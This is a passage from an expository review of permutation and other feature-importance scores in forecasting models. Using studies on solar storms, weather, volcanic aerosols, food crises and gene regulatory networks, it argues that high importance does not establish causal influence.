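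### Solar proton storms

Eruptions on the Sun can send out bursts of protons that damage spacecraft and endanger astronauts. Electrons travel faster and usually arrive near Earth first. In *Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons*, Ali, Sadykov and colleagues (2026) used the electrons to forecast whether the flow of protons would cross the official storm threshold within the next 15, 30 or 60 minutes.

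The data are five-minute readings from August 1997 to March 2020. The models receive ten electron measurements over a window of the previous 3, 6 or 12 hours, plus three flags that mark instrument outages. One model is a random forest that uses the average, spread and slope of each series over parts of the window. The other is a transformer, a neural network that reads the series directly. For each of the nine combinations of window and lead time, the researchers trained the models on earlier data and tested them on later data in seven successive splits.

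They shuffled whole series, one measurement at a time, and averaged the results over five shuffles. Because they shuffled the raw series before the forest summarised them, both models lost the same information. They measured accuracy with the true skill statistic, which is the share of storms predicted minus the share of quiet periods with a false alarm. The importance score is the fraction of this skill lost to shuffling, and the table gives its median over all splits.

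| Electron energy (million electronvolts) | Skill lost by the forest | Skill lost by the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045–0.062 | 6.4% | 13.1% |
| 0.062–0.103 | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.103–0.175 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 1.080 | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Sum over all inputs | 15.4% | 23.0% |

Both models rely most on the slowest electrons, which arrive about 44 minutes before the protons. Electrons at 1.080 million electronvolts arrive about 14 minutes earlier than that. Ali and colleagues suggest that the slower electrons give a clearer signal because detectors count more of them at the start of an event.

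The forecasters may use electrons more than the low totals suggest, because neighbouring energy bands carry similar information and the models lose little accuracy when only one is scrambled. Shuffling the bands as a group would have shown how much skill depends on all of them, but the researchers did not do this. The accuracy measure may also hide some reliance, since it changes only if the model's output crosses the alarm threshold.

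The loss of skill varied widely between splits around the medians. Shuffling the leading band caused no measurable loss in 25–32% of splits, but in the most affected quarter it removed at least 20–50% of the skill, depending on the model. Storms are rare, and for some settings three of the seven test periods contained only two distinct storms, so a score can depend heavily on one event.

The study mostly describes its results in terms of prediction, calling the electrons "precursors" and describing the bands from which the models draw their skill. This reading is right, because intercepting the electrons near Earth would not stop the protons. The researchers also added X-ray measurements of solar flares, which record activity at the Sun itself, closer to the origin of the storm. These measurements had a median importance of zero in both models, lower than that of the electrons, which merely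 arrive ahead of the protons.

Two of the paper's phrases are less careful. It describes its shuffle as removing only the association between the input and the target, but shuffling can also pair a surge in one band with quiet neighbouring bands, which may force the models to extrapolate. The paper also cites earlier work that used shuffling to identify the "solar-wind drivers" of a forecast of magnetic disturbances. The solar wind does drive such disturbances, but physicists know this from physics, and shuffling alone could not have established it.

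### Correcting weather forecasts

In weather forecasting, an "ensemble" usually means a set of simulation runs that start from slightly different conditions or use different physics, whereas in a random forest it means a set of separately trained models. Feik, Lerch and Stühmer use both kinds in *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024). Their inputs come from up to 51 simulation runs, and they average the outputs of ten neural networks trained to correct the simulations' errors.

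The networks predict air temperature two metres above the ground at 122 European weather stations. They were trained on simulations of past weather from 1997 to 2013, and the main test used daily forecasts from 2017 and 2018. Each network links nearby stations and predicts a range of likely temperatures. The error measure, the continuous ranked probability score, compares the whole predicted range with the observed temperature. For a forecast of a single value, it equals the absolute error. For forecasts one day ahead, the networks reduced the score from 1.12 to 0.60.

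The researchers shuffle an input's values in two stages, first between days and then between stations and simulation runs within each day. Shuffling only between days would leave a station's altitude unchanged, since it is the same every day, and shuffling only within days would leave the date unchanged, since all stations share it. The two-stage scheme also ensures that each station's identifier still appears equally often on every day.

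The three leading inputs are the simulated temperature and its maximum and minimum over the previous six hours. Together they account for about 62% of the total importance whether the forecast is for one, three or five days ahead, but their individual shares vary substantially. Since the three are closely related, the networks can apparently switch between them, so a change in their ranking gives little information about the weather.

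Soil temperature ranks fourth, and its importance grows with lead time. Soil warms and cools slowly, so its temperature may remain a useful predictor when the simulated air temperature becomes less reliable. But the researchers trained separate networks for each lead time and reported each input's share of the total importance, so the rise could reflect a difference between the trained networks or a fall in the importance of other inputs. The station's identifier and altitude come next, and the top six inputs make up roughly 80% of the total.

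Feik and colleagues computed the scores from ten individual networks, not from their averaged forecast, so the scores measure how much the individual networks rely on each variable. They describe the results only in terms of prediction and warn that a variable can score low because the simulation forecasts it badly, even if the real variable matters. This warning is especially relevant because nearly all the inputs come from a simulation. For example, simulated soil temperature cannot warm the air at a weather station, although real soil temperature can.

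### Aerosols after a volcanic eruption

In June 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The resulting aerosols, tiny particles high in the atmosphere, absorbed heat there and reflected sunlight away from the surface. In *Using feature importance as an exploratory data analysis tool*, Ries, Goode and colleagues (2025) tracked how much a forecaster relied on aerosol data before and after the eruption.

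The study used two climate models, one simplified and one detailed, and a reconstruction of the real climate from observations. Its forecaster was an ensemble of ten echo state networks, which are neural networks with random internal connections and a trained output layer. The ensemble predicted temperature, either high in the atmosphere or near the surface, one step ahead from recent aerosol levels and temperatures. For the detailed model, it also used a measure of radiation.

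The researchers replaced the last four values of an input with zero, instead of shuffling the input, and measured how much the combined forecast's root mean squared error increased. They had rescaled the data so that zero usually represented a normal value for a climate without the eruption. This method gives a separate score for each date.

In a linear model that fits perfectly, with coefficient $b$ and an input $x_t$ whose average is zero, replacing the value at time $t$ with zero raises the squared error by

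$$b^2x_t^2 .$$

This quantity averages over time to half the permutation score of $2b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$, and is large only on dates when the input is far from normal. The importance of aerosols can therefore rise after an eruption because there are more of them, even if each unit affects temperature as much as before.

In both climate models, the aerosol score jumped at the eruption and then gradually declined. In the simplified model, it was higher for temperatures in the upper atmosphere than near the surface. Ries and colleagues computed the scores on their training data, which could inflate them, but this alone is unlikely to have produced the peak, because simulations without the eruption showed no comparable one.

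Radiation is part of the physical chain from aerosols to temperature, but its importance score stayed nearly flat in the upper-atmosphere forecasts and rose only slightly in the surface forecasts. The researchers suggest that the aerosol measurement captured most of its effect. An analyst who did not know the physics might wrongly conclude that radiation plays little part.

The paper's wording shifts between association and cause. It concludes that the eruption is "at least associated with" changes in upper-atmosphere temperature, but elsewhere describes the scores as measuring the "impact" of aerosols. A causal claim has other support here, because the simplified climate model has aerosols built in as a cause of temperature change. The researchers could also show the eruption's effect without a forecaster by comparing simulations with and without the eruption.

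### Food crises and armed conflict

Forecasts of social outcomes rarely include such a comparison. In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) instead estimated causal effects from observational data and presented them alongside the importance scores.

Two ensembles of boosted trees predicted whether a district would be in a food crisis three months later, each using a different international classification system. The monthly data covered districts in 80 countries from 2007 to 2024. Both ensembles were trained on data from before January 2023 and tested on the following 17 months in 50 countries. The inputs covered weather and crops, conflict, the economy, food security, disaster risk and population.

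The importance scores are SHAP values, not permutation scores. The causal estimates measure how the chance of a crisis changes after the input takes a value that is unusually bad for the district. They control for stable differences between places.

| Input | Predictive importance | Estimated change in the chance of a crisis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Food price level | Highest of all inputs | No effect detected |
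| Index of disaster risk | Second highest | Impossible to estimate, because it changes too little |
| Sudden food price rises | Below the price level | +1.0 percentage points (0.1 to 1.8) |
| Conflict events, first database | Among the lowest | +1.7 points (0.8 to 2.6) |
| Conflict events, second database | Among the lowest | +4.9 points (3.1 to 6.8) |

Conflict had some of the lowest importance scores and the clearest estimated effects. One possible reason is that importance averages over all cases, so an input that rarely changes can score low even if its effect is large. Permutation importance has the same property. In a linear model that fits perfectly, an event that happens in one month out of fifty and raises the target by 10 has an importance of 3.9, while a condition that is present half the time and raises the target by only 3 has an importance of 4.5.

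The causal estimates assume that the data account for the common causes of the shocks and the crises, and failing to detect an effect of food prices does not prove there is none. Predictive importance and estimated effect agreed for only one group of inputs, weather and crop conditions.

Machefer and colleagues explicitly distinguish what the model relies on from what causes crises, but they call their inputs "driver variables" before testing any of them and title a set of SHAP plots "Nonlinear driver responses". A reader who saw only those plots could easily take the food price level for a proven cause.

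*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which forecasts deaths in armed conflicts, contains a similar slip. It measures how much the error rises when an input is removed. In Rwanda, several measures of past deaths and the prevalence of childhood stunting each scored above 0.4. The paper correctly explains that a score of 0.4 means a 40% increase in mean squared error, but then says that a more detailed version of the model can "uncover factors underlying conflict fatalities". Stunting could reflect poverty, earlier violence or the period from which the data come, and the score does not distinguish between these.

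### Whether a ranking repeats

An importance ranking is of little use if another shuffle or another month of data would change it. In *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, Choi, Park and Cho (2026) measured how stable these rankings are for three neural forecasters, iTransformer, TimesNet and TimeMixer. Each model predicts many series at once, and the rankings show how much it relies on each of the other series when it forecasts a particular one.

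The researchers used 321 series of electricity consumption, 137 of solar power, and seven readings from an electrical transformer, including its oil temperature. For six or seven target series in each data set, they replaced the recent history of one other series with its history from another date. They repeated this on 512 test cases, with the same 16 rearrangements for every series, and measured the percentage rise in mean squared error.

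They then split the results in three ways and compared the rankings. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Data and forecaster | Different shuffles | Random halves of the test cases | Different periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, iTransformer | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Electricity, TimesNet | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Electricity, TimeMixer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
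| Solar power, iTransformer | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Solar power, TimesNet | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Solar power, TimeMixer | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Electrical transformer, iTransformer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Electrical transformer, TimesNet | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Electrical transformer, TimeMixer | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

Different shuffles usually gave similar rankings. For the electrical transformer, where each target has six other series to rank, a correlation of 0.94 between two rankings means that they differ only in the order of two adjacent series.

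Agreement between periods was much weaker. TimesNet's rankings for electricity were nearly the same in random halves of the test cases, each of which mixed all the periods (agreement of 0.94), but were almost unrelated across four successive periods (0.03). Each period had only half as many cases as a random half, which adds some noise, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. TimesNet apparently relies most on different series in different conditions. Checking only that repeated shuffles agree would not reveal this.

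The three forecasters' rankings also had median correlations with one another near zero (−0.09, −0.01 and 0.10), although all three forecasters received the same test cases and the same shuffles. A ranking can therefore be highly repeatable for one model and still describe little beyond that model.

Single-series scores can also understate how much a model uses the other series together. In one test on the electricity data, replacing one series at a time raised iTransformer's error at the last forecast step by an average of 0.03%, while replacing all the other series together raised it by 53%. Rankings also vary with how far ahead the model forecasts. Scoring a single trained iTransformer at different numbers of steps ahead gave rankings with median correlations of only 0.15 to 0.48.

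Choi and colleagues distinguish between series related to the target, series useful to a given predictor, and series that a trained model uses. They state that their scores measure how much a fixed model relies on each series, not causal influence. The differences between the forecasters' scores support this caution, since the same data cannot have three different sets of causes.

### Finding faults and choosing inputs

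Knowing which inputs a model relies on is still useful, especially when it reveals a fault in the data. In the solar study, one satellite's electron detectors can also register energetic protons during intense events. A high importance score for these detectors might have meant that the forecaster was partly detecting the storm it was supposed to predict, but they scored close to zero. The outage flags also scored close to zero, which suggests that the models were not using gaps in the record as a warning sign.

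In the climate study, the importance of past surface temperature rose sharply around 1996, years after the eruption. The researchers traced most of the rise to one of the five simulation runs, in which temperatures had suddenly increased. They would need more runs to tell whether that warming was a chance event.

Importance scores can also help an analyst simplify a forecaster. Sood and Craven examined a neural network that uses 76 inputs from patients' first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether they will die in hospital. Their method selected 31 inputs, mostly in the later hours. A network retrained on only those inputs and hours had an area under the curve of 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original and an average of 0.801 for networks trained on randomly chosen inputs and hours. This confirms that the selected inputs predict death well, but not which of them a doctor should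 try to change.

A high-scoring input can be a reasonable candidate for a causal study, but analysts should not rule out inputs with low scores. In the food-crisis data, a team that investigated only the highest-scoring inputs would have started with the price level and might never have examined conflict.

### How readers understand the scores

Researchers often introduce causal wording when they summarise someone else's results. *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (2023) describes an earlier study as using the LASSO to "pinpoint the most critical drivers of food security". The LASSO keeps inputs that improve the forecast and drops those that add little, whether or not they are causes.

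Papers can describe permutation importance more carefully without using more words. *Statistical and Machine Learning Approaches for Estimating Visitation to Natural Spaces* (2026) used a random forest to estimate monthly visitor numbers in the UK. Activity recorded on the fitness app Strava had the highest permutation importance, and the paper says that it contributed most to the model's predictions. A causal reading would make no sense here, because app users who record a walk in a park are already among its visitors.

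Two small user studies suggest that readers can read causation into an explanation that does not state it. *EUCA* (2021) showed participants bar charts of input importance. Some tended to assume the relationships were causal, and participants were likely to use the scores to decide which inputs to act on first.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports a related mistake. Four participants took an input's current contribution to a prediction as evidence of whether to raise or lower that input. But the contribution at the current value does not show how a different value would change even the model's own prediction.

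Neither study estimates how often readers in general make these mistakes, and both used charts of importance or contributions rather than permutation scores for a forecaster. Readers could make the first study's mistake with permutation scores, because it requires only a ranked list, but the second study's mistake requires a sign, which permutation scores lack.

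## Checks against experiments that changed the input

Gene regulation offers the clearest check on causal readings of importance scores, because biologists can turn down one gene at a time and see which others respond. The task is not forecasting, but researchers make the same inference that Castro and colleagues made about oil wells. They train an ensemble to predict one variable from the others and treat a predictor's high importance as evidence that it causes the predicted variable.

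A gene's **expression** is the amount of RNA that a cell copies from it. Some genes, called regulators, carry the instructions for transcription factors, which are proteins that raise or lower the expression of other genes. A **gene regulatory network** is a causal graph with an arrow from each regulator to the genes it directly affects. Biologists can intervene on a gene by disabling it completely (a knockout) or lowering its expression (a knockdown).

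### How GENIE3 draws arrows

Huynh-Thu, Irrthum and colleagues (2010), in *Inferring Regulatory Networks from Expression Data Using Tree-Based Methods*, introduced GENIE3, which builds a network in five steps.

1. Rescale every gene's expression to a variance of 1.
2. Pick one gene as the target and train 1,000 trees to predict its expression from that of all the other genes.
3. Compute each input gene's importance. A high score counts as evidence for an arrow from that gene to the target.
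4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with every other gene as the target.
5. Rank all the scores in a single list.

With 100 genes, the list has 9,900 possible arrows, two for each pair of genes.

GENIE3 mainly uses variance-reduction importance instead of permutation importance. When a tree splits a set $S$ of $n$ cases into $S_1$ and $S_2$, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases, the split earns

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(S)-n_1\mathrm{Var}(S_1)-n_2\mathrm{Var}(S_2),$$

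where the variances are those of the target. A gene's importance is the total over all splits that use it, averaged over the trees. Huynh-Thu and colleagues write that Breiman's permutation importance gives very similar results in most applications but takes much longer to compute.

The two measures can differ for a target that no gene predicts. GENIE3's trees grow until they fit the training data almost perfectly, so the scores for each target add up to about the same total, however poor the predictions are on new data. Permutation scores for such a target would all be close to zero on held-out data. Surprisingly, the networks became less accurate when the researchers weighted each target's scores by how well its model predicted unseen cases.

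### Why the two directions get different scores

In the earlier two-variable example, $X$ and $Y$ each scored 1.28 as a predictor of the other, so comparing the scores could not show the causal direction. With more genes, the two scores for a pair usually differ.

Suppose gene $A$ regulates three targets, each equal to $0.8A$ plus independent noise of variance 0.36. $A$ has a permutation score of 1.28 as a predictor of each target. When a model predicts $A$ from the three targets, each target scores only about 0.25 because their information overlaps, so in this example the larger score correctly matches the direction from $A$ to its targets.

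Suppose three independent genes regulate one target, $C = 0.5A_1+0.5A_2+0.5A_3$ plus noise of variance 0.25. Each regulator scores 0.5 as a predictor of $C$, but $C$ scores 2 in the best prediction of $A_1$, which is $C-0.5A_2-0.5A_3$. Choosing the direction with the larger score would therefore wrongly identify $C$ as the regulator of $A_1$.

| Network | Score for the correct arrow | Score for the reversed arrow |
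|---|---|---|
| One regulator, one target | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| One regulator, three targets | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| Three regulators, one target | 0.5 | 2 |

In both larger networks, the higher score is for the direction that runs from the gene with the most links to the other gene. An analyst who takes the higher score as the causal direction will tend to be right if most highly connected genes are regulators with many targets, and wrong if most are targets with many regulators.

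### DREAM4 and *E. coli*

DREAM4 was a competition to recover networks from simulated data. GENIE3 was used in the part with five networks of 100 genes, which the organisers had taken from the known networks of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. For each network, entrants received 100 expression profiles. In each profile, the simulator had slightly changed the activity of all the genes at once, so the data included no single-gene experiments.

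GENIE3 came first of twelve, with a score of 37.4 against 28.2 for the runner-up. The score averages the negative logarithms of two p-values, so random guessing would almost never reach 37. The lists of predicted arrows still contained many errors. Precision is the share of predicted arrows that are real, and recall is the share of real arrows that the method predicts. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which would be 1 for a perfect ranking, was between 0.15 and 0.23.

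Huynh-Thu and colleagues then tested the directions, using a slightly better version of the method.

- When they swapped the two scores for every pair of genes, the overall score fell from 40.5 to 14.7.
- Among true one-way links, GENIE3 preferred the wrong direction 20% of the time for its most confident predictions and 26–28% of the time in longer lists. Guessing would be wrong half the time.
- When the answer key ignored direction, GENIE3 scored 36.7 and CLR, a method that cannot orient links, scored 35.8. With directions included, the scores were 40.5 and 31.6.

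GENIE3's advantage over CLR therefore came almost entirely from orientation. This is consistent with the argument that graphs with the same joint distribution give the same scores, because the simulated networks were not an arbitrary mixture of graphs. Regulators with many targets are common in real gene networks, and in networks with such regulators the direction with the larger score tends to be the true one. GENIE3 also did worse on genes with several regulators. In the network it predicted best, it ranked the true regulator first for about two thirds of the genes that had only one, but it performed poorly at finding even one regulator for genes with three or more.

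The real *E. coli* data contained 907 expression profiles, and biologists had confirmed 3,433 links among 1,471 genes. In the first test, the researchers allowed only known transcription factors as inputs. GENIE3 did about as well as the best of four competing methods, but biologists had already supplied the direction of every link, as the engineers had in the oil fields.

In the second test, any gene could be a regulator. Precision never exceeded 6%. The paper describes the predictions as only slightly better than random guessing in one place and as no better in another. It suggests several possible reasons, including redundant experiments, an incomplete list of true links, and differences between the simulator and real bacteria.

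The *E. coli* data also show that a better predictor can give a worse network. With known transcription factors as inputs, one setting of the forest had a lower prediction error than another but ranked the true links less accurately.

### Knowing which gene was changed

A different part of DREAM4 did include single-gene knockouts. *From Knockouts to Networks* (Pinna, Soranzo and de la Fuente, 2010) describes the method that won that part. It measures how much each gene's expression changes when another gene is missing, then lowers the rank of links that could be indirect.

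Seçilmiş, Hillerton and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge of the perturbation design is essential for accurate gene regulatory network inference*, compared ten methods on the same simulated knockdown data. Five methods received a record of which gene the experimenter had targeted in each sample, and five, including GENIE3, used only the expression levels. The methods given the record scored higher at every noise level. On the cleanest data, some of them were almost perfect, while the methods without it stayed below an AUPR of 0.6. When the researchers scrambled the record, the methods that used it did no better than chance.

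On a subset of real *E. coli* data with known targets, the informed methods had AUPRs of 0.30–0.38 and the others 0.01–0.03. The comparison somewhat favours the informed methods, because the links they were scored against also included each gene's effect on itself. In the simulations, these self-links accounted for much of the informed methods' accuracy at high noise, though not at lower noise.

### CausalBench

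Larger experiments became possible when biologists learned to knock down genes and then measure expression in individual cells. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from two such experiments, one on the leukaemia cell line K562 and one on the retinal cell line RPE1. The paper's table lists about 325,000 cells, about 303,000 of them with a targeted gene, but its text gives the number of interventional samples as over 200,000 in some places and over 400,000 in another. The experiments targeted 622 genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1.

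Nobody knows the complete network, so the benchmark uses held-out cells to check predicted arrows. For an arrow from $A$ to $B$, it compares the expression of $B$ in cells with $A$ knocked down and in untouched cells. It measures the gap between the two distributions with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A high average over all predicted arrows means the method found strong effects. The benchmark also takes pairs with no predicted path from $A$ to $B$ and counts how often a statistical test detects a change in $B$ when $A$ is knocked down. Even a perfect network would have a rate of about 5%, because the test produces false alarms.

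GRNBoost works like GENIE3 but uses gradient-boosted trees, and here it used only the untouched cells. It was compared with methods that included causal discovery methods, which search for the graph that best fits the data under stated assumptions. Among these, GES uses only untouched cells, and GIES extends it to use knockdowns. DCDI-G also uses knockdowns and fits a neural network.

The last two rows of the table come from a later competition, which Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues organised to encourage better use of the knockdowns (*The CausalBench challenge*, 2023).

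| Method | Uses knockdowns | Average effect, K562 | Average effect, RPE1 | Missed effects, K562 | Missed effects, RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRNBoost | No | 0.133 | 0.110 | 12.6% | 11.0% |
| GES | No | 0.164 | 0.151 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 | 0.143 | 18.3% | 14.0% |
| DCDI-G | Yes | 0.183 | 0.188 | 18.2% | 13.5% |
| BetterBoost | Yes | 0.447 | 0.611 | 16.5% | 11.5% |
| Mean Difference, top 1,000 | Yes | 0.590 | 0.712 | 17.0% | 12.2% |

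GRNBoost missed the fewest effects in the original benchmark, but the directed links it predicted had some of the weakest effects. It tied for first place on K562 and for second on RPE1 in the overall ranking, which weighted both measures equally. The results were similar when its links were compared with databases of known gene and protein interactions, most of which do not record direction. GRNBoost recovered 68% of the known links in K562 and 87% in RPE1, but its precision was 22% and 9%, below the 26% and 14% for randomly chosen links.

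The methods that used knockdowns did no better overall than those that did not, and GIES did slightly worse than GES on average effect. This surprised the researchers, because interventions should make directions easier to identify. Computing limits may be one reason. GES, GIES and DCDI-G could not handle all the genes at once, so the researchers ran them on groups of 30 to 50. A gene outside a group can then be a hidden common cause of genes inside it, but some of these methods assume there are no hidden common causes.

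### What the challenge changed

BetterBoost is the most direct test of adding experiments to importance scores. It ranks each arrow from gene $A$ to gene $B$ first by a statistical test of whether knocking down $A$ changed $B$. It uses GRNBoost's importance score only to break ties and to rank arrows from genes that were not knocked down. The average effect more than tripled on K562 and rose more than fivefold on RPE1.

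Mean Difference ranks each arrow from $A$ to $B$ by how much the average expression of $B$ changed when experimenters knocked down $A$, without using a prediction model. Its top 1,000 arrows had larger average effects than BetterBoost's.

Some of this gain is unsurprising because the benchmark gives higher scores to arrows with large knockdown effects in held-out cells, and these methods select arrows with large knockdown effects in training cells. A short list of strong candidates will also have a higher average than a long list like GRNBoost's. The results show that knockdown effects repeat in new cells and that importance scores predicted them poorly. The arrows may still be indirect, since knocking down $A$ may affect $B$ through other genes.

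The winning methods also performed poorly on genes that nobody had knocked down. When the researchers supplied only a quarter of the knockdowns, BetterBoost's average effect fell to 0.345 on K562 and 0.314 on RPE1. The average effect fell by a smaller proportion for SparseRC, a causal method that assumes a few initial disturbances spread through the network.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (2025), the journal version of the benchmark, attributes to an earlier version the finding that interventions did not help. Methods from the challenge now lead its ranking, even when they use only a quarter of the knockdowns. BetterBoost did well on the knockdown measures but not on the databases, while Mean Difference did well on both.

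*In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) predicted the results of knockdowns that nobody had performed. Adding these predictions to the real data before running the best challenge methods reduced the rate of missed effects.

The most recent comparison, *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026), is less encouraging for causal discovery. Sprengel and Velten first simulated networks of ten genes and knocked down each gene in turn. They scored the methods on a combination of precision and recall that gives more weight to precision, where 1 is perfect. Two causal methods, AVICI and DCDI, scored 0.92 and 0.90. Mean Difference scored 0.80, GIES 0.76, and GRNBoost2, a faster version of GRNBoost, 0.53.

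Sprengel and Velten attribute GRNBoost2's low score to its tendency to reverse arrows, which researchers had also seen in GENIE3 on knockdown data. GENIE3 had oriented most links correctly in DREAM4, where the networks had a different shape. The networks in this test were random graphs with about five arrows among ten genes, so few regulators had several targets. Without such regulators, importance scores provide little basis for telling a cause from its effect.

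The ranking changed when the researchers used real data from melanoma cells. Experimenters had targeted 248 genes, and 221 remained after quality control. On a favourable selection of 40 genes, Mean Difference agreed best with the knockdowns, followed by a version of AVICI trained on simulated gene data and then GRNBoost2. The other causal methods performed close to random. STAT1 is a well-studied regulator of immune genes, but GRNBoost2 and GIES drew some arrows into it from genes that biologists place downstream of it. With all 221 genes, no two methods shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows.

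### Why both sides can cite this evidence

Tree ensembles have often matched or beaten causal discovery methods on data from real cells, but they reverse the direction of many causal links in simulations, and simple knockdown comparisons beat them by a wide margin. These results are compatible because finding related genes and determining which one affects the other are separate tasks, and many benchmarks mainly test the first. For example, Chen and Mar (2018) ignored direction in *Evaluating methods of inferring gene regulatory networks highlights their lack of performance*, and GENIE3 and most other methods still did poorly on single-cell data.

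Causal methods can fail at both tasks when their assumptions are wrong. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?*, added one problem at a time to simulated networks of 25 genes. The table gives the approximate AUPR for finding linked pairs, regardless of direction. NOTEARS is a causal method that fits linear equations and allows no feedback loops.

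| Simulated data | NOTEARS | GENIE3 | Plain correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 80% of readings replaced by zero | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 16 hidden common causes | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Single-cell measurements often contain false zeros because the equipment misses genes with low expression. With enough false zeros, NOTEARS, the causal method, no longer outperformed plain correlation, and with hidden common causes, all three methods performed similarly. The clean simulation also favors NOTEARS because both use the same kind of linear equations. Real cells also have feedback loops, but weak loops had little effect on NOTEARS in these tests. About 70% of its arrows were still correct and 3% were reversed. For correlation, which cannot distinguish the two directions, 23% were correct and 23% were reversed.

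The poor results of causal methods on real cells are therefore evidence about those methods and their assumptions, and do not make importance scores any better at determining causal direction. Where GRNBoost ranked highly, it was mainly because it listed so many directed links that it missed few effects.

### Search advertising at eBay

Businesses can run similar experiments by switching off something that predicts sales. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, studied eBay, where sales rose and fell with spending on search advertisements. Standard regressions on these data implied very large returns from the advertisements.

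When eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its own name, almost all the visitors who would have clicked them came through the ordinary search results instead. The company then switched off its other search advertisements in randomly chosen regions, and sales showed no statistically significant fall. Many people who clicked had already intended to buy, so intention was a common cause of clicks and purchases. The researchers did not compute permutation scores, but clicks would probably have scored highly in a sales forecasting model that included them and had no measure of intention.
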